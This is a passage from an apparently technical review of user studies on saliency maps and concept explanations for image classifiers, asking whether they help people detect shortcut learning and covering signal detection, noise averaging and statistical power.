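The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 70% becomes 0.524. For display A, d′ is 0.524 − 0.253 = 0.27. For display B, it is 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78.

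The formula assumes that users' suspicion of each classifier follows a bell curve, and that users report a shortcut when their suspicion passes a threshold. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion of the flawed classifier and that of the sound one, in standard deviations. If a display only makes people more willing to report shortcuts, it lowers the threshold, so both rates rise but d′ stays the same.

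False alarms matter even more when shortcuts are rare. If one classifier in ten has a shortcut, only 11% of the shortcuts that users report are real with display A, and 18% with display B.

### The snow experiment counted only hits

The researchers who built the wolf classifier tested whether 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one machine learning course, could find its flaw. The students saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's superpixel maps and answered again.

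Before seeing the maps, 12 of the 27 participants mentioned snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

This is a hit rate of 93%, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because no students examined a classifier that relied on the right features. Many students might also have blamed the snow if the classifier had used the animal's face and one superpixel of snow had happened to score highly. The study also had no control group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the photographs without any maps, especially after being asked whether they trusted the classifier.

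The example also suits superpixels unusually well. Snow covers a large, uniform area, so a superpixel can consist almost entirely of the shortcut.

The same team's experiments on text come closer to measuring both kinds of error. Crowd workers compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier, one trained on the original posts and one trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words. The original version did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on religious and atheist web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers saw six highlighted words for each of six posts and had to say which version would do better in the real world. They did this well with every explanation method. Being suspicious of classifiers in general would not have helped them, because they had to choose one of the two.

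In another test, crowd workers without machine learning expertise deleted words they considered irrelevant. Retraining the classifier without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages. Deleting useful words would have lowered accuracy, so the result reflects the workers' mistaken deletions as well as their correct ones. Both experiments used only single words, so they don't show whether phrases would have worked better.

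### Did the network use the picture or the caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested pixel maps on networks that could learn from the picture, the caption or both. They wrote captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In others, a random word replaced the correct caption in some or all of the photographs.

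To find out what each network had learned, they tested it on photographs without captions. If it still did well, they concluded that it had relied on the picture. By this test, all the networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, which of the two a network used more depended on how reliable the captions had been.

Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps for one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two map methods. The methods were integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients of many noisy copies of a photograph. In each task, workers saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10.

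Workers using the maps chose the right answer 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Treating the 300 tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 58%, but it should be wider because each worker answered six times. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the cab class, workers who saw maps for the network trained with reliable captions rated the caption as more important than the picture. According to the test without captions, this is a false alarm, but a network that does well without captions might still change its answer when there is one. A better test would put the word "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab and check whether the network's answer changes.

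For any given network and class, at most one of the two map methods led workers to the right answer. Both methods score individual pixels, so the difference can't have been due to granularity.

Even so, larger units might have made the question easier. In an invented example, the caption fills 5,000 pixels with an average score of 0.4, and the picture fills the other 45,176 with an average of 0.1. The caption looks four times as bright, but its scores add up to 2,000, while the picture's add up to about 4,518. A worker looking at the pixel map has to decide whether importance means brightness or the total. A map with one unit for the caption and one for the picture would spare the worker this decision, but whoever made the map would have to choose between the average and the sum, and would already have to suspect the caption.

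### Testing a concept instead of marking a place

Kim and colleagues proposed a different kind of explanation, called TCAV, which gives one score to a concept for a whole class of pictures. It works as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as captions, and a set of random pictures.
2. Record the network's internal responses to both sets, and train a simple classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept.
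3. For each picture of the class, calculate whether the class score would rise if the network's internal response moved slightly in that direction.
4. Report the share of pictures for which it would rise.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

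In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of the test without captions. Kim and colleagues checked the scores themselves and never showed them to the crowd workers. The 52% for pixel maps also reflects people's mistakes in reading the maps, so the two results aren't comparable.

### Shortcuts that users do not know about

The experimenters had told the crowd workers to consider the caption, but in practice users often don't know what the shortcut might be. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three shortcuts in the training pictures: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one dataset, for example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried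 the tag.

They then checked whether each network really used the shortcut. They took pictures that lacked the shortcut and that the network had not assigned to the associated class, added the shortcut, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a network flawed if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and sound if it switched in fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class. This test detects a network that can classify pictures correctly without the tag but still changes its answer when the tag is added, which the test without captions would miss.

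The first part of the study involved no human judges. It compared maps with SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look.

| What the comparison tests | Maps compared | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection when the shortcut is known | flawed network's map of a tagged picture, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | low similarity |
| Detection when the shortcut is unknown | flawed and sound networks' maps of an untagged picture | high similarity |
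| False alarms | flawed and sound networks' maps of a tagged picture | high similarity |

Pixel maps could reveal tags and stripes when the shortcut was known, but were less effective for the blur. When the shortcut was unknown, none of the methods could reliably distinguish flawed networks from sound ones. The maps were also prone to false alarms, in which a sound network appeared to rely on the shortcut.

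The comparison for unknown shortcuts is a hard test because its X-rays don't contain the tag, so a map can't mark it. This matches the situation of a user who never comes across a tagged X-ray. SSIM is also an imperfect substitute for a human reader. It usually averages similarity over the whole picture, and a 20-by-20-pixel tag covers only 0.8% of a 224-by-224 X-ray. Two maps could differ completely at the tag and still score high, although a radiologist would notice the difference at once.

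In the second part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess a dog-breed classifier. They told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training pictures that had most influenced the output. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, and gave a reason.

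None of the explanations helped uninformed participants detect the shortcut. Even among participants who knew what to look for, only TCAV showed evidence of a benefit, and only when the shortcut was visible.

A low rating alone doesn't count as a hit. The participant's reasons matter too, because someone might reject a flawed classifier over a few odd mistakes without noticing the stripes.

The two experiments don't establish that superpixels reveal unknown shortcuts and pixels don't, because the studies differ in almost everything else too. With LIME, 25 of 27 students found the snow, but the snow was large, the students had more training, and two of their ten photographs showed mistakes that pointed to it. Uninformed participants in the later study failed with SmoothGrad, but nobody in that study saw superpixels.

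Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users who already suspect a visible shortcut make the map for a picture that contains it and for the class the shortcut predicts. A map of an untagged X-ray, or a map for another class, might not show the problem. TCAV has a similar limitation because someone has to supply pictures of the tag, so it can confirm a suspected shortcut but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody suspected.

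*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle suggests that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation detect them. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a user would notice it.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can cause false alarms because it depends on the picture as well as on the network. Randomisation tests check for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the new map with the original. If the two look alike, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Kim and colleagues cite 2018 research that found maps from randomised networks could resemble those from the trained network.

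Integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying an average gradient by the difference between that pixel and a reference picture, which is often completely black. If the reference is black and an X-ray has a white tag in a black corner, the black pixels around the tag score 0 for every network because they match the reference. The white pixels get a nonzero score for almost any network, even one with random weights. The tag therefore stands out on the map, perhaps with its letters still legible, whether or not the network uses it.

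Averaging over a region can remove this illusion or preserve it, depending on how the method handles signs. Suppose the tag has 400 pixels with independent random scores, as often negative as positive. If the method keeps the signs, the scores mostly cancel, and their average is typically about a twentieth of the size of a single score. If it drops the signs before averaging, the average is about 80% of the size of a single score (for scores that follow a bell curve), and the tag looks important at any granularity.

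Randomised networks would also be useful in user studies. If people see maps from a network that has learned nothing, any rule they believe it learned is a false pattern. An experimenter could show such maps at the pixel level to one group and averaged over superpixels to another, then compare how often each group reports a false pattern. The study of word heatmaps with random scores used the same idea, but its participants rated words instead of looking for patterns.

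### What averaging does to noise and to a small shortcut

Larger units can reduce false alarms because averaging cancels some of the noise in pixel scores. They can also reduce hits, because a region may contain more than the shortcut.

If we divide the 50,176 pixels of a standard photograph into 50 equal regions, each region has about 1,004 pixels. If every pixel score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average of n scores has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging over a region therefore cuts the noise by a factor of √1,004, or about 32.

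Now suppose that a 400-pixel tag lies within one of these regions. Each of its pixels has a true score of 1, and the other 604 pixels have a true score of 0, so the region's average is 400/1,004, or 0.40. Relative to the noise, the shortcut still stands out 0.40 × 31.7 = 12.6 times as clearly as one of its pixels did before averaging. If the region fitted the tag exactly, the shortcut would stand out √400 = 20 times as clearly.

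If k of the n pixels in a region belong to the shortcut, the gain is k/√n. Averaging 1,004 pixels therefore helps only if the shortcut covers more than about 32 of them. A 20-pixel mark would have a gain of 0.63, so it would stand out less after averaging than any one of its pixels did before.

These gains assume independent noise, but the attributions of neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. If every pair of pixels in the region has noise with correlation r, the standard deviation of the average is

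σ · √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

For the tag of 400 pixels in a region of 1,004, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between pixels | Noise reduced by a factor of | Clarity of the tag compared with one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the benefit of averaging, and at 0.2 averaging does more harm than good. The noise can't fall by more than a factor of 1/√r, however large the region. Real correlations weaken with distance, so using a single value of r is a simplification.

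The comparison with one pixel may also overstate how much averaging helps human readers. Viewers see many pixels at once, so 400 slightly brighter pixels next to each other may be visible as a patch. Viewers can therefore do some averaging by eye, without being limited to superpixel boundaries.

### A theorem that favours grouping, and what it leaves out

Gong and colleagues prove that averaging gradients within groups never makes a map less stable. They compare the map of a trained network with that of an ideal network trained on unlimited data. Averaging both maps reduces the squared difference between them by

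Σ |S| · Var(error in S)

where S is a group of pixels, |S| is its size, and the error is the difference between the two networks' gradients at each pixel. The more the errors vary within a group, the more of them averaging removes. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. Gong and colleagues argue that they may be nearly independent within superpixels, because the algorithm that draws the superpixels uses no information about the network.

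However, the theorem averages the ideal map too, so a shortcut that averaging blurs out of both maps doesn't count as a loss. By this measure alone, a map with one region for the whole photograph would be at least as good as any other, even though it couldn't show where anything was. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested faithfulness, and found that very large superpixels reduced both stability and faithfulness. Dividing ImageNet photographs into 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels worked well. At 224 by 224 pixels, each superpixel then contains about 25 to 50 pixels, compared with roughly 1,000 in each of LIME's 50 default superpixels.

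The shape of the groups mattered as well as their number. One test starts with a blank picture, reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the network recovers its answer. Plain pixel gradients scored 54.2%, where higher is better. Superpixels raised the score to 62.9%, while the same number of square patches scored 58.0% and the same number of random pixel groups scored 42.9%. If a study finds an advantage for superpixels over pixels, the cause could therefore be their outlines rather than their size.

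Another problem with treating these errors as noise is that two networks trained on different pictures may have different gradients because one has learned a shortcut that the other hasn't. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that instability may matter less to someone debugging a particular network, because the map should reflect that network's own behaviour. People looking for shortcuts are usually doing this kind of debugging, so greater similarity between maps is not always an improvement.

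### Does the choice of regions matter?

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents OSCAR, an automated test that compares three networks. In one experiment, the network under test learns to classify hair as blond or not blond from photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women and nearly all the others are men. A second network predicts gender, and a third learns to classify hair from more balanced photographs. For each network, OSCAR averages the attributions within each region, ranks the regions in each photograph and takes each region's median rank across all photographs. It then measures how closely the rankings of the first two networks agree beyond what the third can explain. Close agreement suggests that the hair classifier uses gender as a shortcut.

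The choice of regions made very little difference. For ResNet50, this correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 with two sizes of square grid and with 64 or 256 superpixels. On chest X-rays, where the possible shortcut was the patient's sex, it was between 0.90 and 0.92.

The similar results across partitions don't show that granularity is unimportant. The attributions came from Grad-CAM at ResNet50's last convolutional block, which has only 49 cells for the images used, and every partition had more regions than that. Finer partitions could only divide up the same smooth blobs, so the similarity was almost inevitable. A fairer test of region size would start with pixel-level attributions or use far fewer regions.

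According to the paper, coarse grids favour cues that are spread across the picture, while fine grids may capture localised cues better but become noisy if the regions are too small. For partitions with very unequal regions, the paper suggests adjusting for area or replacing the average with a high percentile, such as the 90th. A percentile could also reduce dilution. The tag fills 40% of its region, so without noise the average score there would be 0.40 and the 90th percentile would be 1. If the tag filled less than 10% of the region, the 90th percentile would be 0 and the tag would not appear on the map.

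Users of OSCAR don't need to know what the shortcut looks like, which is useful when people can't see how a scan reveals a patient's sex. But someone still has to suspect that sex is the problem and train a network to predict it. The method also requires roughly aligned pictures, such as faces or chest X-rays, whereas the snow in photographs of wolves might appear in a different place each time.

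### Do concept explanations work better than heatmaps?

A heatmap may mark the right place without showing what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces CRP, a version of LRP meant to show both. CRP passes the output score back through one chosen feature map at a time, giving a separate heatmap for each "concept". It also shows pictures in which that feature map contributed strongly to the output, so that users can guess what it detects.

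For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marks the head, so a user might conclude that the head determined the model's prediction. But this map adds the contributions of all the concepts together. Separate maps distinguish a red spot and black eyes on the head from dots on the body and stripes on the wings, and the dotted texture contributes most. Smaller pixels or larger superpixels would not separate the concepts, because two of them can share the same place. However, the concept names are the researchers' interpretations of the example pictures, and another viewer might describe the same feature map differently.

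Achtibat and colleagues report that CRP had advantages over several traditional attribution maps in a user study. Even a large advantage would be weak evidence about the effect of unit size, because CRP gives users several heatmaps instead of one, plus example pictures and a score for each concept. This extra information could help regardless of how large the marked areas are.

*ConEx*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, also tested its concepts on people. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of example pictures. Their selections were correct 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, two older concept methods. Participants could select up to three of the five options or none, so chance performance is not simply 20%.

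The 58 participants also said whether they could recognise each concept and described it in a word or two. They recognised 70.5% of the concepts from ConEx, 62.3% from MCD and 49.5% from ACE. Their descriptions agreed most for ConEx. In a separate task, participants rated ConEx's sets of concepts 8.3 out of 10 on average for clarity and 8.5 for how well they matched the class, but they did not rate any other method.

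None of these tasks involved an ordinary heatmap or a shortcut. They show that people can recognise the concepts, but not whether people can tell when a classifier relies on the wrong one.

ConEx might even hide a shortcut such as a classifier's use of snow to recognize wolves. A language model proposes visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and the method keeps only those that appear in at least 15% of the class's pictures and whose area overlaps enough with the object. Snow around a wolf barely overlaps with the wolf, so this filter would probably remove it even if the language model had proposed it. The explanation for a husky on snow would then consist of parts such as ears and fur. Their measured influence on the "wolf" score might be small, which would suggest that the classifier relies on something else, but users would notice this only if the display showed the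 size of that influence instead of rescaling the map to full brightness.

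## How far tests of user comprehension reach

Experimenters can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from other measures. User studies of saliency maps mostly rely on five such measures, and a person can do well on each without knowing how the model works.

| Measure | What a good result shows | How to get one without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | the explanation feels clear | read a clear introduction |
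| Rated importance | people read the display as intended | match deeper colours to higher ratings |
| Simulation task | people can predict the output for the test pictures | name the highlighted object |
| Choice between models | people can tell which model is better | count right answers and always pick the leader |
| Performance with AI help | the person and the AI decide well together | copy an AI that is usually right |

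### Ratings of understanding and importance

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each and asked the workers three times how well they understood the explanation method. On a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", the average rating was 3.7 after a short description of the method, before workers had used the explanations. It was 3.8 after the task and 3.5 once workers had seen their scores.

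According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, self-rated understanding fell most, from 3.9 to 3.0, among people who had used Grad-CAM maps to judge ImageNet predictions. One worker was surprised to have scored little better than chance, having thought they "had a good idea of the model". The drop may just reflect disappointment, so the later ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

Participants' ratings of importance have a narrower use, because they can show whether people read a saliency map correctly but not whether they understand the model. In the word-heatmap experiments with random scores, a participant could have read every colour perfectly even though there was no model to understand.

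### Simulation tasks and maps that reveal the answer

Asking users to predict the model's output is a better test, but a map on the test picture can reveal the answer. If the map highlights a cat, the user can answer "cat". *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a bird detector's map marks the upper half of the picture whenever the model detects a bird, and the lower half otherwise. Anyone who notices this will predict perfectly without learning what makes the model detect a bird.

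Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this problem by showing maps only during training. Participants then predicted the classifier's output for new pictures without maps. The score for each kind of map is

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after the same training without maps

Another group trained with maps that mark whatever is visually conspicuous, regardless of the classifier, to test whether maps help merely by making people look more carefully. *Sparks of Explainability* explains that half of the wolf and husky examples were classification errors so that people who relied on prior knowledge would do badly.

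| Task | Pixel gradient | Grad-CAM | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a background shortcut | 1.06 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Two similar kinds of leaf | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet pictures, half of them misclassified | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The earlier finding that pixel gradients were more useful than Grad-CAM for leaves rests on a lead of only 0.03, and in the last of three sessions both groups got 82.4% right. With about 30 people per group, this is hardly evidence that Grad-CAM's cells are too large for leaves. The groups differed much more on huskies and wolves, getting 84.1% and 73.3% right in the last session.

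Participants can score well in this design and still misunderstand the classifier. If the classifier responds to any light background, a participant who believes that it recognises snow will predict correctly as long as every light background in the test is snow. Experimenters can rule out only the mistaken beliefs that would lead to wrong predictions on their test pictures.

### Choosing between models and predicting the effect of blur

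Im and colleagues tested people with machine learning experience on two tasks. In the first, participants compared two ResNet18 networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels, the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabeled "bus or train". After seeing 32 training examples, participants answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to classify a particular picture correctly, and three about which one to deploy.

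In the second task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer when a rectangle spanning 60% of the picture's width and height was blurred. Some participants saw maps only in training, while others also saw them in the test. The "oracle" was an artificial map designed to reveal the right answer through simple highlighting patterns.

| Correct answers | Model choice, maps in training only | Model choice, maps throughout | Blur, maps in training only | Blur, maps throughout |
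|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without maps scored 67.8% on model choice and 56.9% on blur. None of the 12 differences from these baselines was significant at the corrected threshold of .0083. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result on model choice, depending on whether people could see the maps during the test.

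The study was too small to show that the maps were useless. The widths of its confidence intervals for model choice are consistent with about 90 answers per group, or roughly six people. Even if all the answers were independent, a map would have needed to raise accuracy from 68% to about 88% to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold. For the oracle shown throughout, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21. Im and colleagues concede that they could have missed very small improvements, but they could also have missed large ones.

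The training examples showed both models' answers, so participants could also have done well on model choice by noticing which model was right more often and picking it every time.

Participants' written descriptions show what they noticed about the model, which the scores don't. In the blur task, if the model had found no bus or train in the original picture, its answer didn't change. This pattern appeared in 83.3% of descriptions by people without maps, but only 12.5% of those by people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One Grad-CAM user wrote that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The maps may have drawn attention to details and away from a simpler rule, though this is one pattern from a few free-text answers.

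### HIVE: believing a prediction and telling predictions apart

HIVE's main studies also measured what people did with the explanations. In the agreement task, workers saw a picture with one prediction and its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

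BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small regions of a picture. It makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each one and predicts the class with the highest total.

| | Birds, Grad-CAM | Birds, BagNet | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
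| Found the correct class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Found the correct class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Found the model's choice, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| Found the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

People shown Grad-CAM maps of birds believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. If belief in a correct prediction counts as a hit and belief in a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is 0.15, compared with 0.50 for BagNet.

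Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. But the study had no comparison group that judged predictions without explanations, so participants may have trusted the AI from the start. The researchers left this group out because the class names were hidden and its members would have had no relevant information. Their answers could still have shown how often people say "correct" by default.

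Random guessing in the distinction task would be right 25% of the time. A worker who always chose the most striking heatmap could do well when the model was right, because that map often belongs to the predicted class. This strategy would fail when the model was wrong, and accuracy did fall to near chance on those pictures.

Elisha and colleagues argue that a map should match the user's question. Here workers had to work out why one class fitted better than another, but each map explained only one class. Maps of the differences between classes might have worked better.

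HIVE's simplified displays also limit what it can show about the effects of detail. The researchers removed similarity scores and weights from one method's explanations and showed only the last two steps of another's decision process, which can have up to ten. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding such values misrepresents how these models decide. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of what a study should test. That objection is decisive for a comparison of fine and coarse maps, because simplifying the fine map would remove the difference being tested.

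### When people have a decision to make

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with real decisions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The simulated AI's explanations were either pictures of similar meals or lists of ingredients, not saliency maps.

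In the simulation task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and were right 64% of the time on average with either explanation. Because the true fat content was on the screen and the AI was right 75% of the time, anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 11 percentage points above the average participant.

Another 102 people made the decision themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. If the AI was again right 75% of the time, they could have done about as well by copying it. Diagnostic accuracy in the spinal X-ray study has the same weakness as a measure of comprehension.

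In the simulation task, 62% of participants preferred the example pictures, but 63% of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, the decision-makers did better with the pictures, answering 63% correctly, compared with 48% with the lists. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations in either task, so the evidence that simulation tasks mispredict performance comes mainly from cases where the AI was wrong.

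Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a simulation task forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. If so, people might prefer fine maps when an experimenter tells them to study the model, and coarse ones when they are making a diagnosis. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the example pictures, as participants did in the simulation task. Asking users to say what they infer from a map could therefore change their conclusions.

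### How often maps have helped

Romy Müller, who also ran the railway-track experiments, reviewed 68 user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance*. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. A study whose conditions gave different results can fall into all three groups, and a benefit in a single condition is enough to count, so the figures don't show how large or consistent the effects were.

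How much saliency maps helped users depended most on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to find a bug or bias in the model, but they didn't help people understand why the model confused two similar classes. They rarely helped people, even experts, classify pictures themselves, though they did help people learn to tell similar categories apart when the relevant detail was hard to find without guidance.

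Saliency maps helped people judge the model mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the picture only when the prediction was right.

Few studies examined how the content of an image affects whether a map helps. In one, people could use maps more easily when the class was defined by a single object than by the whole scene or the relations between objects. Maps also became less useful as the distinguishing features of two classes became more similar. In a medical study, maps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present, and led physicians to report disease in healthy patients.

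Müller found only two studies that varied how a map looked rather than where it placed the highlights, and only one of these, the spinal X-ray study, compared finer with coarser maps. The review excludes studies that used text or measured only understanding, so its evidence is mainly about how well users perform with images.

Two 2025 reviews describe similar problems. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, which it attributed mainly to differences in how researchers measured them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* distinguishes perceived performance, such as clinicians agreeing that explanations "would help" diagnosis, from measured performance, such as a comparison of accuracy before and after AI support.

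*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That count is probably too low, because *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022, though it used different selection criteria.

### Why a five-point difference is hard to establish

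Suppose that people predict a classifier's output correctly 55% of the time with one map and 60% with another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called 80% power. The number of independent judgements they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.60, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 judgements per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

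Judgements by the same person are usually not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m judgements and any two of them have correlation r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 12 judgements per person, each group needs about this many people:

| Rise in accuracy | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 60% | 128 | 268 | 689 |
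| 55% to 65% | 32 | 66 | 168 |
| 55% to 75% | 8 | 15 | 39 |

The HIVE results suggest that all these values of r are realistic. In the distinction task with Grad-CAM maps of birds, workers averaged 71.2% on five pictures that the model had classified correctly. If their answers had been independent, the standard deviation between workers would have been about 20 points. It was 33.3, which implies an r of about 0.43. Part of this correlation comes from some workers getting easier pictures than others. In the agreement task with the same kind of map, r was below 0.1.

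The cat and horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues found almost exactly this rise, from 55.1% to 60.7%, with about 450 judgements per group. By the formula, an experiment this size would detect a true five-point difference only about a third of the time, even if the judgements were independent. An analysis that allows for some pictures being harder could do somewhat better. Small studies also tend to reach significance when chance has enlarged the difference, so their published effects are often too large.

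If every participant saw both maps, differences in ability would cancel out and the study would need fewer people. But participants would carry what they learned about the classifier from the first map over to the second. Varying the order would balance this effect on average but would not remove it for any individual.

Most researchers don't report such a calculation. Of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman examined, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size.

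### Results that may not carry over

At least 61.8% of the studies in Müller's review tested laypeople, while 8.8% tested experts in the images' subject matter and 5.9% tested AI experts. A radiologist might notice that a highlight is in an implausible place, or might read more medical reasoning into it than a layperson would. Results from crowd workers can't show which happens more often. Even so, 68.2% of the papers that Peters and Carman examined contained at least one conclusion about people in general or across all contexts.

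Most of the evidence also comes from older convolutional networks. Müller found that 42.6% of studies used a ResNet, 20.6% a VGG and 13.2% an Inception network. Current models need separate tests, partly because they may produce different-looking maps and make different mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, whereas experimenters often choose trials so that the classifier is wrong in half of them. A benefit to users on wrong predictions matters much less when the classifier is rarely wrong.

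Sessions are also short. HIVE's Grad-CAM studies took 6.9 minutes on average, and those of Colin and colleagues took about five to eight. Someone who uses maps every day might learn to ignore the exact edge of a Grad-CAM blob, or might stop looking at the maps. Only a study over weeks or months could show whether an early difference between fine and coarse maps lasts.

Users can do poorly even when the maps are faithful. BagNet's heatmaps contain exactly the evidence that the network adds up, and to find the model's choice, workers only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. They managed this for about half the pictures when the model was right and about a third when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked alike.

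Müller also found that even badly distorted maps usually made little difference to performance. People in those experiments may not have needed the map for the task. If people do just as well with maps from a network with random weights, the experiment can't show whether a faithful map would help.
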